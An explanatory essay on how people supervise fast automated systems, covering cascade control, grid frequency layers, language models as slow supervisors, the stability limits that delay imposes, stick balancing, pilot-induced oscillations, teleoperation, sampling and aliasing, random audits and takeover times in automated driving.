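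The human body also divides work between slow and fast pathways. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, averaging 0.64 micrometres in diameter, and carries detailed information slowly. The nerve from the balance organs has about 20,000 fibres, averaging 2.88 micrometres, and carries coarser information fast. Together they let a cyclist steer accurately on rough ground, which would not be possible with either alone. Matni and colleagues add that the steering would fail if the trail changed faster than vision could follow.

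Their paper also describes a test in which a four-legged robot walked on stepping stones, where a missed stone meant a fall. Researchers could put the rule about where to place the feet in the slow planning layer, the fast control layer or both. With the rule in both, the robot missed no stones in 140 steps. It failed 5 times with the rule only in the fast layer and 6 times with it only in the planning layer. This is a small test on one robot, but it suggests that a safety rule in the fast layer is still useful when the slow layer has the same rule.

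A theorem in the paper gives a condition for safety when a slower layer chooses a safe speed and a faster layer tracks it. Imagine a robot approaching a wall. The safety rule lets the robot close the gap at a rate of at most α times the remaining distance. The inner loop's tracking error shrinks at a rate λ. The robot is safe if λ is greater than α and the starting distance is at least:

(K × M / (λ − α)) × the initial tracking error

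K is how sharply the safety margin changes with position, and M is a constant of the tracking loop. If λ is only just above α, the robot needs a lot of room. Raising λ from 2α to 11α cuts the required room to a tenth. Designers can therefore accept a smaller difference in speed between the loops if they leave a larger margin, which may be useful when they can't change either loop's speed.

Matni and colleagues concede that engineers still lack quantitative methods for choosing how many layers to use and what information the layers should exchange. Engineers can use speed ratios to rule out a bad arrangement, but not to determine which layers a system should have.

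### Frequency control on the power grid

The power grid is probably the best example of people working in a slow loop over fast automation. Supply and demand have to match continuously. The North American grid runs at 60 cycles a second (60 Hz), and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, the organisation responsible for the grid's reliability, describes the layers of control that respond to these changes.

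| Layer | Time range | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Spinning generators give up stored energy, which slows the fall in frequency |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds | Governors on the generators raise output and stop the fall |
| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | Central software and dispatchers return the frequency to 60 Hz |
| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Grid organisations move reserves into place for current and later problems |
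| Time control | Hours | Small changes of target correct the accumulated error |

Governors respond first, without dispatchers, acting within milliseconds to seconds and using only the frequency at their own generator. Dispatchers take part in secondary control, where they make manual adjustments in addition to those of the central software. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) likewise distinguishes local, automatic primary control from secondary control, which is run from a central control room and may be manual or automated.

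Primary, secondary and tertiary control begin at about 10 seconds, 1 minute and 10 minutes, so each level after the first starts 6 to 10 times later than the one before. These figures mark when each level becomes active rather than its time constant, but their spacing is close to what Skogestad recommends.

The dispatchers have minutes to work with because primary control leaves the grid stable, although off target. A governor typically has a 5 per cent "droop", meaning that it would use the generator's full output to counter a frequency error of 5 per cent, or 3 Hz. Its extra output is proportional to the error, so it would disappear if the frequency returned to 60 Hz. The governor can therefore hold the frequency steady slightly below 60 Hz but can't restore it. A slower layer has to do that by changing how much the generators normally produce.

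The slower layer also has to avoid undoing the work of the faster one. Suppose a generator fails in a neighbouring region and the frequency falls by 0.02 Hz. Governors in this region raise output by 10 megawatts (MW), which flows out to the neighbour. Software that looked only at exports would find 10 MW too much and reduce generation at the worst moment. NERC's formula for the region's control error prevents this with a term for frequency. Leaving out small corrections, it is:

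Error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10B(actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B, the frequency bias, is the region's expected contribution in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, written as a negative number. With B = −50, the error is 10 − 10 × (−50) × (−0.02) = 0, so the central software does not correct the extra output.

In time control, people adjust a setpoint in the way a cascade requires. Electric clocks that count the grid's cycles run fast when the frequency is above 60 Hz, and at 60.002 Hz they gain 1.2 seconds in 10 hours. When the error reaches a threshold, such as 10 seconds on the eastern grid, a monitor can ask the regional organisations to lower their target frequency to 59.98 Hz until the error falls below 6 seconds. This takes just over three hours if the frequency averages 59.98 Hz. NERC's standards no longer require these manual corrections, but each grid may still make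 them.

European operators divide the work in much the same way. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, describes a first automatic reserve that acts within seconds to stabilise the frequency. According to *Report on balancing 2026* (2026) by Statnett, Norway's grid operator, both automatic and manual reserves then restore it to 50 Hz. Operators exchange the two kinds of restoration reserve on separate European platforms, with PICASSO handling automatic activation and MARI manual activation, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators.

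### Language models as slow outer loops

Like a human supervisor, a language model can interpret a complicated situation but is too slow to control a motor or stabilise a voltage. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems that combine these models with conventional controllers and recommends using the model as a slow supervisor. The model revises goals, limits or controller settings every few seconds or minutes. Between revisions, the settings stay fixed while a controller with proven stability acts within milliseconds.

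This lets engineers apply existing theory to the model's faults. They can treat its response time as a delay, a failed call as a lost message after which the controller continues with its last settings, and a wrong answer as a disturbance that pushes the controller's commands away from their correct values. If the inner loop tolerates disturbances and the model's errors are bounded, the system should stay within some distance of its goal. That distance grows with the size of the errors and the time between revisions.

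The weak point is the assumption that the errors are bounded. If a supervisor sets a plausible but badly wrong target, a stable inner loop will carry it out efficiently. Designers can put a filter between the model and the controller that makes the smallest change needed to make an unsafe command safe, but the filter protects only against dangers someone has written into it. Du and Chan present their stability argument as a design template rather than a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

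They also find that guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the fast loop. Their examples include LLM4PLC, which writes industrial control code that engineers can verify before anyone runs it, and SayCan, which proposes actions for a robot and checks that each is feasible. RT-2, at the other end of the range, issues a robot's actions directly in less than a second and has essentially no formal guarantees.

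Putting a person above the model adds a third layer, and the speed ratios multiply. Skogestad gives the example of four nested loops, each 10 times slower than the one inside it. If the fastest has a time constant of 10 seconds, the slowest has one of 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. With a ratio of 4, the slowest would have a time constant of under 11 minutes. A person who supervises a model through several layers of other software may therefore wait a long time to see the effect of a decision, even though every layer below is fast.

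### What a person needs from the inner loop

For a person to work as the outer loop, the person must be slow enough and the inner loop must be stable while nobody changes its target. A simple test is to hold the target fixed for as long as the person might be away and see whether the system settles. The health checks in Amazon's 2025 outage, which kept removing and restoring healthy servers, would have failed this test, and no choice of target would have helped. Some systems never settle because their work keeps changing. Skogestad cites batch production in chemical plants as a case where the usual separation into layers can fail.

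The person also needs to see slow variables that show serious harm while there is still time to act. An operator who looks every five minutes can't follow 30 individual adjustments, but can follow average response time, hourly cost or the number of servers in use. However, an average can look normal while a small group of customers gets no service.

The target should remain suitable until the next look. Skogestad compares a fixed speed with a fixed heart rate as targets for a marathon runner who wants the fastest possible time. The heart rate is the better target because its best value changes less with conditions, whereas a runner holding a fixed speed may be unable to keep it up or may finish with energy to spare. By the same reasoning, a response-time target, unlike a fixed number of servers, still makes sense if demand doubles between two looks.

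Finally, neither layer should bypass the other. If the manager can rewrite its own response-time target, the operator no longer controls it. If the operator adds servers by hand while the manager is running, the two work against each other. The operator needs to change the manager's target or limit instead, or switch the manager off before taking over. Grid engineers had a similar problem with governors and central software, and solved it by making the slow layer's calculation account for what the fast layer does.

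Even when all this holds, any disturbance that the inner loop can't measure goes uncorrected until the operator acts. Suppose a faulty update makes the online service show wrong prices. Pages still load quickly, so the manager has nothing to correct, and it even adds servers if low prices attract more customers. If the update goes out just after the operator has checked the service, almost five minutes pass before the next check, and fixing the prices takes longer still. Checking more often would shorten the wait but also bring the operator closer to the speed at which the loops interfere.

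If a plant must not exceed a limit, Skogestad advises moving that limit down into a faster layer. For the online service, that would mean an automatic check that compares prices with the previous version and stops the update if the number of changed prices exceeds a threshold, which the operator would still set.

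## Delay: when a late correction fails or does harm

If an operator needs 5 minutes from alert to effect, a correction based on the state of the service at noon takes effect at 12:05. That may be too late to help. If a faulty job deletes customer records between 12:00 and 12:02, stopping it at 12:05 saves none of them, though it does no further damage. The correction may also do harm if conditions have changed since noon. If the operator sees idle servers at noon and orders the removal of 50, and demand returns at 12:03, the removal at 12:05 creates a shortage. The delayed Enactor at Amazon caused this kind of harm when it overwrote a newer plan with an old one.

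A stronger correction can't recover the deleted records, and it would make the shortage worse. Control theory provides a way to calculate how strong a delayed correction can safely be.

### The strongest correction a delay allows

Suppose the operator switches the manager off and adjusts capacity by hand. Let x be the error, here the number of servers the service lacks, and let τ be the delay. Leaving out the time the service takes to settle, the simplest model is:

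dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

The operator adds servers in proportion to the shortage as it was τ earlier, and k sets the strength of this response. With no delay, the shortage would shrink smoothly to zero for any positive k.

Suppose 100 servers fail at noon, and the operator sees readings 5 minutes late and corrects 20 per cent of the shortage or surplus they show each minute. From 12:05 the operator adds 20 servers a minute, and by 12:10 the shortage is gone. But the operator is still responding to the reading from 12:05, when the service lacked 100 servers, and over the next five minutes adds another 50, creating a surplus. The operator then removes too many, and by 12:27 the service is 24 servers short.

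These swings shrink, but with a large enough k they would grow. At the boundary they keep the same size, so a wave of constant height, x = cos(bt), has to satisfy the equation:

−b sin(bt) = −k cos(bt − bτ)

The two sides match when bτ = π/2 and k = b, so the loop is stable only if kτ is below π/2 (about 1.57). At that limit, one full oscillation takes 2π/b, which is four times the delay. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) derives the same limit and period in a model of roots.

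Overshoot begins at a much lower strength. An error that dies away without crossing zero has the form x = exp(−ut/τ), and substituting this into the equation gives kτ = u exp(−u). The right-hand side is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, so no such solution exists when kτ is larger than that. *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (2014) derives both limits with elementary mathematics. Between the two limits, the error always oscillates but the oscillations fade, according to *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020).

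With a 5-minute delay, the operator can correct at most about 31 per cent of the error per minute, and has to stay near 7 per cent to avoid oscillation.

| Error corrected per minute | k × delay | What happens after a sudden error |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.35 | It shrinks without overshoot, and 90% is gone after about 25 minutes |
| 20% | 1 | The correction overshoots by 50%, and later swings are smaller |
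| 31% | 1.55 | Swings of about 20 minutes each hardly shrink |
| 40% | 2 | The correction overshoots by 150%, and the next swing is larger still |

Halving the delay would double both limits. In a team, some people's corrections may take effect after 3 minutes and others' after 7. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that if a loop is stable when the whole correction arrives after a single delay, it is also stable when the same total correction is spread over delays with the same average. The proof assumes that the spread stays fixed, so it doesn't cover an operator who takes 3 minutes in one incident and 30 in the next.

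### Faults that grow during the delay

The missing servers stay missing until someone replaces them, but many faults grow by themselves. A simple model adds a growth term:

dx/dt = a x − k x(t − τ)

Without correction, the fault doubles every 0.69/a minutes. To hold it, the operator has to correct faster than it grows, so k must exceed a. The delay also sets an upper limit on k, because the loop is stable only if:

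τ < arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

As k falls towards a, the right-hand side rises towards 1/a but never reaches it, so no choice of k works unless a times the delay is below 1. With a 5-minute delay, the fault must take more than about 208 seconds to double.

| Fault doubles every | Growth in 5 minutes | Corrections that hold it, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 32-fold | None |
| 4 minutes | 2.4-fold | 17% to 21% |
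| 10 minutes | 1.4-fold | 7% to 27% |

Suppose a fault affects 20 customers at noon and the operator's first correction takes effect at 12:05. By then the fault affects 640 customers if the number doubles every minute, but only 28 if it doubles every ten minutes. If it doubles every four minutes, control is possible in theory, but the operator has to stay within a range of about four percentage points without knowing exactly where that range lies.

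### What prediction can add

An operator who knows how quickly a fault grows can correct for the size it will have in five minutes instead of the size on the screen. The forecast also has to include corrections already under way, which the automated manager accounts for by subtracting its pending orders from the shortage. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* uses the same idea in a model of human balance, in which the control force depends on delayed readings and the forces the person has applied since those readings.

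With a perfect forecast, the limit on the product of a and the delay disappears. Real forecasts have errors, which grow during the next delay. For example, an operator might make one correction every 5 minutes, each sized to remove the whole predicted fault. If the fault doubles every minute, any part the correction misses grows 32-fold before the next one, so the fault shrinks only if the forecast is accurate to within about 3 per cent. If the fault doubles every ten minutes, it still shrinks with a forecast error of up to about 71 per cent.

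Such accuracy is hardest to achieve when the fault grows quickly. If the operator assumes a doubling time of 60 seconds and the true figure is 50, the fault grows 64-fold in five minutes instead of 32-fold, and the correction removes only half of it. The same proportional error for the ten-minute fault makes the forecast wrong by only 7 per cent. No model can forecast a new fault that begins during the delay.

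People also need experience to predict well. Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, studied 6 people with many days of practice and 25 with one day. They compared a model of human balancing that uses delayed readings directly with one that compensates for the delay by prediction. Both required the brain to have an internal model of the task. A stick balancer can build that internal model over hundreds of attempts, but an on-call operator may meet a particular failure only once.

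### The shortest stick a person can balance

A leaning stick is a growing fault, because the further it leans, the faster it falls. Short sticks fall faster than long ones, so a person's delay determines the shortest stick they can hold. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, use a limit from earlier work by Stépán and others:

L = ¾ g τ²

L is the length of a uniform stick and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the delay makes the shortest stick that can be balanced four times as long. At this limit, the stick's growth rate times the delay is √2, or about 1.4. This is higher than the limit of 1 for the growing fault because a stick has inertia and the model's balancer responds to the stick's speed as well as its angle.

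To test the formula, the researchers asked 27 people to balance a stick on a computer screen by moving a mouse. Reaction delay in this task averaged 270 milliseconds, and the equipment added another 122. After ten minutes of practice with a 5-metre stick, each person tried a series of lengths. They succeeded at a length if they kept the stick within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. The researchers then repeated the test with extra delays of up to 300 milliseconds, in steps of 50.

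For a person with average reactions, the formula's minimum length is 1.13 metres with no extra delay and 3.52 metres with the longest. The shortest stick people could balance grew roughly with the square of the delay, and the curve fitted well for 21 of the 27 people. But a stick of the minimum length would leave no room for error, and everyone needed a longer one. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in perceiving the stick and carrying out the correction. On average, an error of more than 14 per cent in the angle-based part of the correction would have made the stick unstable.

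*Instability and Information* (2015) reports that novices kept a real 56-centimetre stick upright on a fingertip for 14 seconds on average and, with practice, for more than 100 seconds on their third day. They dropped a 25-centimetre stick far sooner. By the formula, the maximum tolerable delay is 276 milliseconds for the longer stick and 184 for the shorter one.

How well people can control a system also depends on what they watch. According to *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016), balancing a long stick while looking at a low point on it is much harder than balancing a shorter stick while looking at its tip. A graph that barely moves early in a fault could handicap an operator in a similar way.

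### Pilots who make an oscillation worse

Unlike a balanced stick, which falls if nobody acts, most aircraft stay stable if the pilot lets go of the controls, but a pilot's corrections can produce violent swings. Engineers have long called these pilot-induced oscillations. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) prefers "pilot-involved" because it attributes most severe cases to the design of the aircraft.

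In January 1960, the automatic stabiliser on a T-38 training jet caused a small, rapid pitching motion while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. The pilot switched the stabiliser off and tried to counter the motion by hand, and a new oscillation started at 1.2 cycles a second. It reached 5 g in each direction within about one cycle and grew to 8 g, close to the aircraft's design limits. The aircraft recovered when the pilot stopped trying to correct the motion.

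Delay is one of the main causes of such events. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, a chapter of the same National Research Council report (1997), explains that excessive lag narrows the range of gains a pilot can use. Gain is how strongly the pilot responds to an error, like k in the equations. Stress often raises gain, so a pilot in trouble may respond more strongly when the loop is least able to tolerate it.

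The delay can also increase with the size of the pilot's commands, because the control surfaces on the wings and tail have a maximum speed and fall behind when the commands call for faster movement. Stronger commands then raise both k and τ. This happened to a YF-22 test fighter in April 1992, about 40 feet above a runway in California. As the pilot raised the landing gear, the control software changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. The nose swung up and down four or five times, with the tail surfaces moving at their maximum rate, and the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot survived. The flight-test team had left the engine's thrust-vectoring nozzles active, against a rule for low-altitude flight, and this made the response much stronger than the pilot expected.

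Smooth performance is weak evidence that an aircraft will remain stable. In flight tests of an F-14's backup controls, which moved the tail at up to 10 degrees a second instead of 35, a pilot approached a refuelling tanker in careful stages. The aircraft handled well until about 5 feet from the refuelling basket, then swung violently as soon as it made contact. Recordings from a later, similar event showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled in the last seconds. The pilot had switched from following the tanker to aiming at the basket, which required precision of inches rather than feet.

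Boeing dealt with a similar problem in its 777 by changing the control software. None of the first five test pilots had any difficulty during landing, but in a test landing in July 1994, the aircraft pitched down on touchdown, and the pilot's corrections set off three cycles of pitching. Engineers removed a delay that appeared when the pilot reversed a large command, and they cut one software gain from 8 to 3 at touchdown. These changes reduced both τ and k in the simple equation.

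### Moving and waiting

People who operate machines at a distance have found another way to cope with delay. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long a simple handling task took when the signal between operator and machine arrived late. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, extended the work to more complex tasks. Most operators began to move and wait without being told to. They made a movement without feedback, waited to see its result, and then made another.

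This prevents the repeated correction that causes oscillation, because each decision takes the previous one into account. The cost is time:

completion time ≈ time without delay + number of waits × delay

Ferrell could therefore predict how long a delayed task would take from measurements made with no delay at all.

An operator who needs 100 more servers could order them all at noon and check again at 12:06, when the order has had its full effect. If the order falls 20 per cent short, the operator can order the missing 20 servers at 12:06. If that order also falls 20 per cent short, the shortage is down to 4 servers by 12:12. Continuous correction at the safe rate of 7 per cent a minute takes about 25 minutes to remove 90 per cent of the shortage.

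However, the move-and-pause strategy works only if the system stays still while the operator waits. A manipulator does nothing between commands, but an automated manager left running makes 30 adjustments in 5 minutes. The task also has to allow pauses. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study for remote surgery, people guided a robotic arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began to move and pause in early trials, and the researchers had to impose pacing and a time limit to prevent this.

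Engineers can also build waiting into a controller. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) add an "act-and-wait" strategy to a remote driver's delayed commands in order to stabilise the vehicle.

### Sending goals instead of movements

Waiting adds much more time to a task over long distances. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, put the average delay for a manipulator on the moon at 2.6 seconds, which they thought operators might tolerate. For Mars they gave a minimum of 188 seconds, roughly the one-way signal time when the planet is closest. A task with 20 waits would take 52 seconds longer on the moon and, counting the round trip, about two hours longer on Mars. The on-call operator's 5-minute delay is much closer to the delay for Mars.

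Their answer was to reduce the number of waits by giving the remote machine more to do between commands. They called this supervisory control and described three loops:

- The remote loop connects a computer at the distant site to the machine's sensors and motors. It pursues a short-range goal without waiting for the operator.
- The supervisory loop runs through the person, who occasionally sets goals, adjusts the machine's characteristics and, if necessary, guides it directly.
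- The local loop connects the person to a computer model of the remote machine, which predicts what the machine will do and gives an immediate substitute for delayed feedback.

The remote loop can respond to touch at once, while the person sends instructions across the delay only when the goal changes. If the machine can complete five movements per instruction, the 20 waits become 4, and the waiting time on Mars falls from about two hours to 25 minutes. This arrangement is much like a cascade, but Ferrell and Sheridan arrived at it because of the delay.

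They also showed how much a well-chosen goal can help the machine. In one example, a gripper has to move block A past block B without hitting B or a wall. To find the best sequence of movements, a computer has to search 2 million arrangements of the gripper and blocks. If a person divides the job into "move B aside" and "move A into place", the computer does two searches of 20,000 arrangements each.

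Their laboratory's experiments were less clear-cut. In a simulation by S. G. McCandlish, practised operators moved a block from one hole to another and could call on automatic routines for parts of the task, such as centring the block. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands, but not at first. Operators initially did worse on the part they still did by hand, and used the help to make the job easier rather than to improve their score. When the routines were unreliable, operators kept calling up the display to check that the system was working. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, found that supervisory control had an advantage with or without a 3-second delay.

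Ferrell and Sheridan expected direct control to be quickest when the delay is short, and the best division of work to shift towards the machine as the delay grows. They did not conclude that the machine should make every decision. Without a supervisor, it would need all the person's versatility to handle a task that nobody had fully defined beforehand.

### How far the equations apply to operators

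The equations describe a person who corrects continuously and in proportion to the error, but even stick balancers don't quite do that. In *Bistable dynamics of control activation in human intermittent control* (2014), people balancing a virtual stick held the cart still for much of the time. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* describes how, when people balance a real stick on a fingertip, phases with almost no movement alternate with bursts of large corrections.

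The limits of 31 and 7 per cent therefore apply best to someone who keeps adjusting capacity while watching an out-of-date graph, or to a team whose members all do so. They also apply to an automatic rule that uses five-minute-old data. An operator who waits for the result of one change before making another can safely make much larger changes.

An operator who stops a process once and leaves it stopped cannot set off an oscillation, so the 208-second limit doesn't apply either. The harm depends on how large the fault has become when the stop takes effect. Suppose a fault doubles every minute, far too fast for proportional correction with a 5-minute delay. If the alert goes out when the fault affects 1 customer in 10,000, a stop at 12:05 limits it to 32 in 10,000, which may be acceptable to the company. If the alert goes out when the fault affects 1 in 20, it reaches every customer before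 12:05. Choosing k more carefully would not help in that case, but detecting the fault earlier would.

A single stop can still be out of date. If the manager starts replacing the faulty servers at 12:03, a stop at 12:05 may interrupt the repair and leave the service with too few servers. The operator can reduce that risk by checking the current state just before stopping the process, instead of relying on the alert from noon.

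## How often people look and how long they take to respond

Some faults set off an alert, but others, like the wrong prices on the online service, go unnoticed until somebody looks. If the operator looks every 5 minutes and needs 5 minutes to respond, such a fault lasts between 5 and 10 minutes.

### What an operator misses between looks

The sampling theorem limits what anyone can learn from occasional readings. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) explains it with a sine wave, which can't be reconstructed from readings taken at less than twice its frequency. In practice, every cycle needs more than two readings, so an operator who looks every 5 minutes can follow only changes with periods longer than 10 minutes.

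Faster changes can also show up as slow ones that aren't happening, an effect engineers call aliasing. Suppose the service's response time swings between 100 and 300 milliseconds every 6 minutes. An operator who looks every 5 minutes gets these readings:

| Time of look | Response time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | 300 |
| 12:05 | 250 |
| 12:10 | 150 |
| 12:15 | 100 |
| 12:20 | 150 |
| 12:25 | 250 |
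| 12:30 | 300 |

The readings trace a smooth wave that takes 30 minutes, five times as long as the real one. For a true period of P minutes and a look every 5 minutes, the false period P′ follows from:

1/P′ = |1/P − k/5|

Here k is the whole number that makes the right-hand side smallest. With P = 6 and k = 1, the result is 1/30. A swing of exactly 5 minutes gives the same reading every time, so it looks like no change. A swing of 4 minutes 48 seconds looks like a two-hour wave. The operator might blame that wave on customer demand when the cause is a job that runs every few minutes.

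This limit applies to someone who reads only the current value. A graph of the manager's 10-second readings would show the 6-minute swing clearly, though only after it had happened. A graph that plots one reading in every 30 would show the false wave again. Plotting the average of each 5-minute interval would shrink the false wave from 100 milliseconds either side of the middle to about 19, but it would also hide the real swing. The display can preserve evidence of the real swing by showing the highest and lowest values since the person last looked.

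### How people divide their attention

In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders tested whether people look at instruments as often as the sampling theorem requires. Eisma and colleagues describe the experiments. Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Each pointer moved randomly up to a maximum frequency, its bandwidth W. By the theorem, a dial needs 2W glances a second. The undergraduates' average was close to that:

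glances per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

Senders later had five high school students watch six dials, after at least 10 hours of training. They also looked more often at faster dials, but the difference was much smaller:

glances per second = 0.18 + 0.61W

| Dial | Glances per second the theorem requires | Glances per second from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest of four (0.08 Hz) | 0.16 | 0.25 |
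| Fastest of four (0.64 Hz) | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| Slowest of six (0.03 Hz) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Fastest of six (0.48 Hz) | 0.96 | 0.47 |

The students with six dials looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as necessary and at the fastest one half as often as necessary. The dials' bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in both experiments, so by the theorem both groups needed 2.4 glances a second in total. The fitted lines give about 3.1 glances a second for the group with four dials and 1.8 for the group with six.

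Senders thought people might forget the state of the slow dials and go back to check them. People may also have judged how fast a pointer was moving, which halves the number of readings the theorem requires. But that doesn't explain why the two groups differed so much.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. The results closely resembled Senders's, and the new equipment also recorded each pointer's position when people looked at it. The students looked at a dial with a probability that depended on its pointer's angle and speed, rather than at fixed intervals. Their rates of looking were closer to the theorem's when the fast dials were in the middle of the display. *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), another replication, found that how much a dial stands out also affects how often people look at it.

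An operator can use the same strategy by returning sooner to a service that was close to its limit at the last check. This works for gradual changes, but it doesn't protect against a sudden fault in a service that looked healthy, and each extra check on one service delays the next check on another.

People also find it hard to keep looking. According to *Asleep at the automated wheel*, drivers in automated cars showed facial signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes, and several closed their eyes for extended periods. Drivers who steered themselves showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and only after about 40 minutes. Drivers don't have to watch the road continuously at this level of automation, so the study may be better evidence about inactivity than about watching. Even so, it raises doubts about any design that relies on one person watching a screen for a whole shift.

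### A fault that came and went every five minutes

Even engineers who are watching closely can misread a fault that recurs at irregular intervals. Cloudflare (2025), whose network delivers and protects other companies' websites, described such a case in its report on the 18 November 2025 outage.

Cloudflare's software scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot, using a file that lists the traits to consider. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and automation quickly sent it to the whole network so that the scores would keep up with new attacks. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software allowed at most 200.

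That morning, engineers were gradually changing permissions across a group of database machines. On machines that already had the change, the query returned duplicate rows, which pushed the file over the limit. The software that loaded the file then failed, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages.

Each new file was good or bad depending on which machine ran the query, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare notes that recovery of this kind is very unusual for an internal error. Its engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when the company's status page, which runs entirely outside its own network, happened to go down at the same time. Eventually every machine had the new permissions, so every file was bad and the errors became constant.

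The engineers had continuous records of the errors, so this was not aliasing. They saw the pattern correctly but inferred the wrong cause. An intermittent fault also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If half of the machines had the change, each new file would have had an even chance of being good, so a useless repair would have appeared to work half the time after one new file. Waiting for five good files in a row would have reduced the chance of a false success to about 3 per cent, but it would have taken 25 minutes.

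### What a random audit can catch

Nobody can review all 8,640 adjustments that the manager in the running example makes each day, but someone can review a random sample. If a reviewer checks a fraction q of all actions, each bad action escapes review with probability 1 − q. All n bad actions escape with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Share reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one of 10 bad actions | Bad actions needed for a 95% chance |
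|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

Suppose one adjustment in 1,000 is harmful, or about 8.6 a day. Someone who reviews 1 per cent of adjustments checks about 86 a day and has an 8 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one that day. Over 30 days the chance rises to 93 per cent. On average, it takes 12 days for a harmful adjustment to appear in the sample, and about 100 have happened by then.

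Random audits can reveal a recurring fault in time to correct the rule that causes it, but they are nearly useless against a single disastrous action. If reviewers audit 1 per cent of actions, they have a 99 per cent chance of missing it, and even if they select it, they would normally see it only after it had taken effect.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad action in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, q is effectively halved, and a 1 per cent review has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one only after 598 bad actions. The selection also has to be random. A reviewer who checks every hundredth adjustment looks once every 16 minutes 40 seconds, and could always miss a fault that recurs at the same interval.

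### From noticing to acting

A person responds in four steps (notice, understand, decide and act), which correspond to the four active parts of MAPE-K. The Cloudflare timeline shows how long these steps can take, although it does not separate deciding from acting.

| Person | MAPE-K part | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Monitor | 4 minutes, from the first customer errors at 11:28 to the start of manual investigation at 11:32 |
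| Understand | Analyse | 2 hours 5 minutes, until the team was confident at 13:37 that the file was the trigger |
| Decide and act | Plan and execute | 53 minutes, until a correct file was in place worldwide at 14:30 |

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, so a faster alarm could have saved at most 3 of the 182 minutes. Understanding the problem took more than two-thirds of that time.

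The steps can also overlap. At 13:05, before the team had settled on the cause, engineers made two affected services bypass the failing software, which reduced the damage. Once the team knew the cause, it worked on several repairs at once, and the fastest was to restore an earlier version of the file. Engineers stopped the creation of new files at 14:24 and tested the earlier version before sending it out.

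In Amazon's DNS outage a month earlier, by contrast, the repair took about twice as long as the diagnosis. Both incidents were unusually severe and happened at large companies, so we can't infer a typical response time from them. But they show that an operator who answers an alert within a minute may still need hours to take effective action.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Studies of automated driving provide far more measurements of human response. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while a person reads or plays a game. The car then signals the person to take over, and researchers measure the time until they brake, steer or press a button.

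*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total, of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. They took about 1.3 seconds longer if they were holding a phone or other device, and about 1 second less if they had already done one takeover in the experiment.

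In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown. They took almost 20 seconds, probably because the countdown gave them time, so the result is a poor measure of how quickly they could respond. Zhang and colleagues call for more research on this distinction between ability and motivation.

Later meta-analyses have examined how a car should alert the driver to take over. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covering 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with takeover times about 65 per cent shorter and head-up displays with times about 15 per cent shorter. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026) combines 19 studies and finds that vibration generally produces faster responses than a visual signal, especially when the driver is doing a visual task. Combining signals can improve on vibration alone.

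Better alerts mainly help with noticing. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a British study of 97 people in simulators at two universities, also examined what people did after taking over. In each person's eight trials, the car requested a takeover because of roadworks or because congestion had cleared. The rules for the lane-keeping system in the study give drivers 10 seconds to respond, but participants had 30 and did not know about the 10-second rule.

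The average takeover took 3 to 5 seconds, depending on the activity and the site. The fastest took 0.7 seconds, and the slowest, by someone reading a magazine, took 24.4 seconds. Participants who took over quickly did not always do it well. At one site, about 90 per cent of those reading a magazine fully stopped and put it away, but only 12 per cent of those playing a game on a handheld phone did the same. Participants rarely checked their mirrors, and between 10 and 17 per cent, depending on the site, failed to reach the appropriate speed within 30 seconds.

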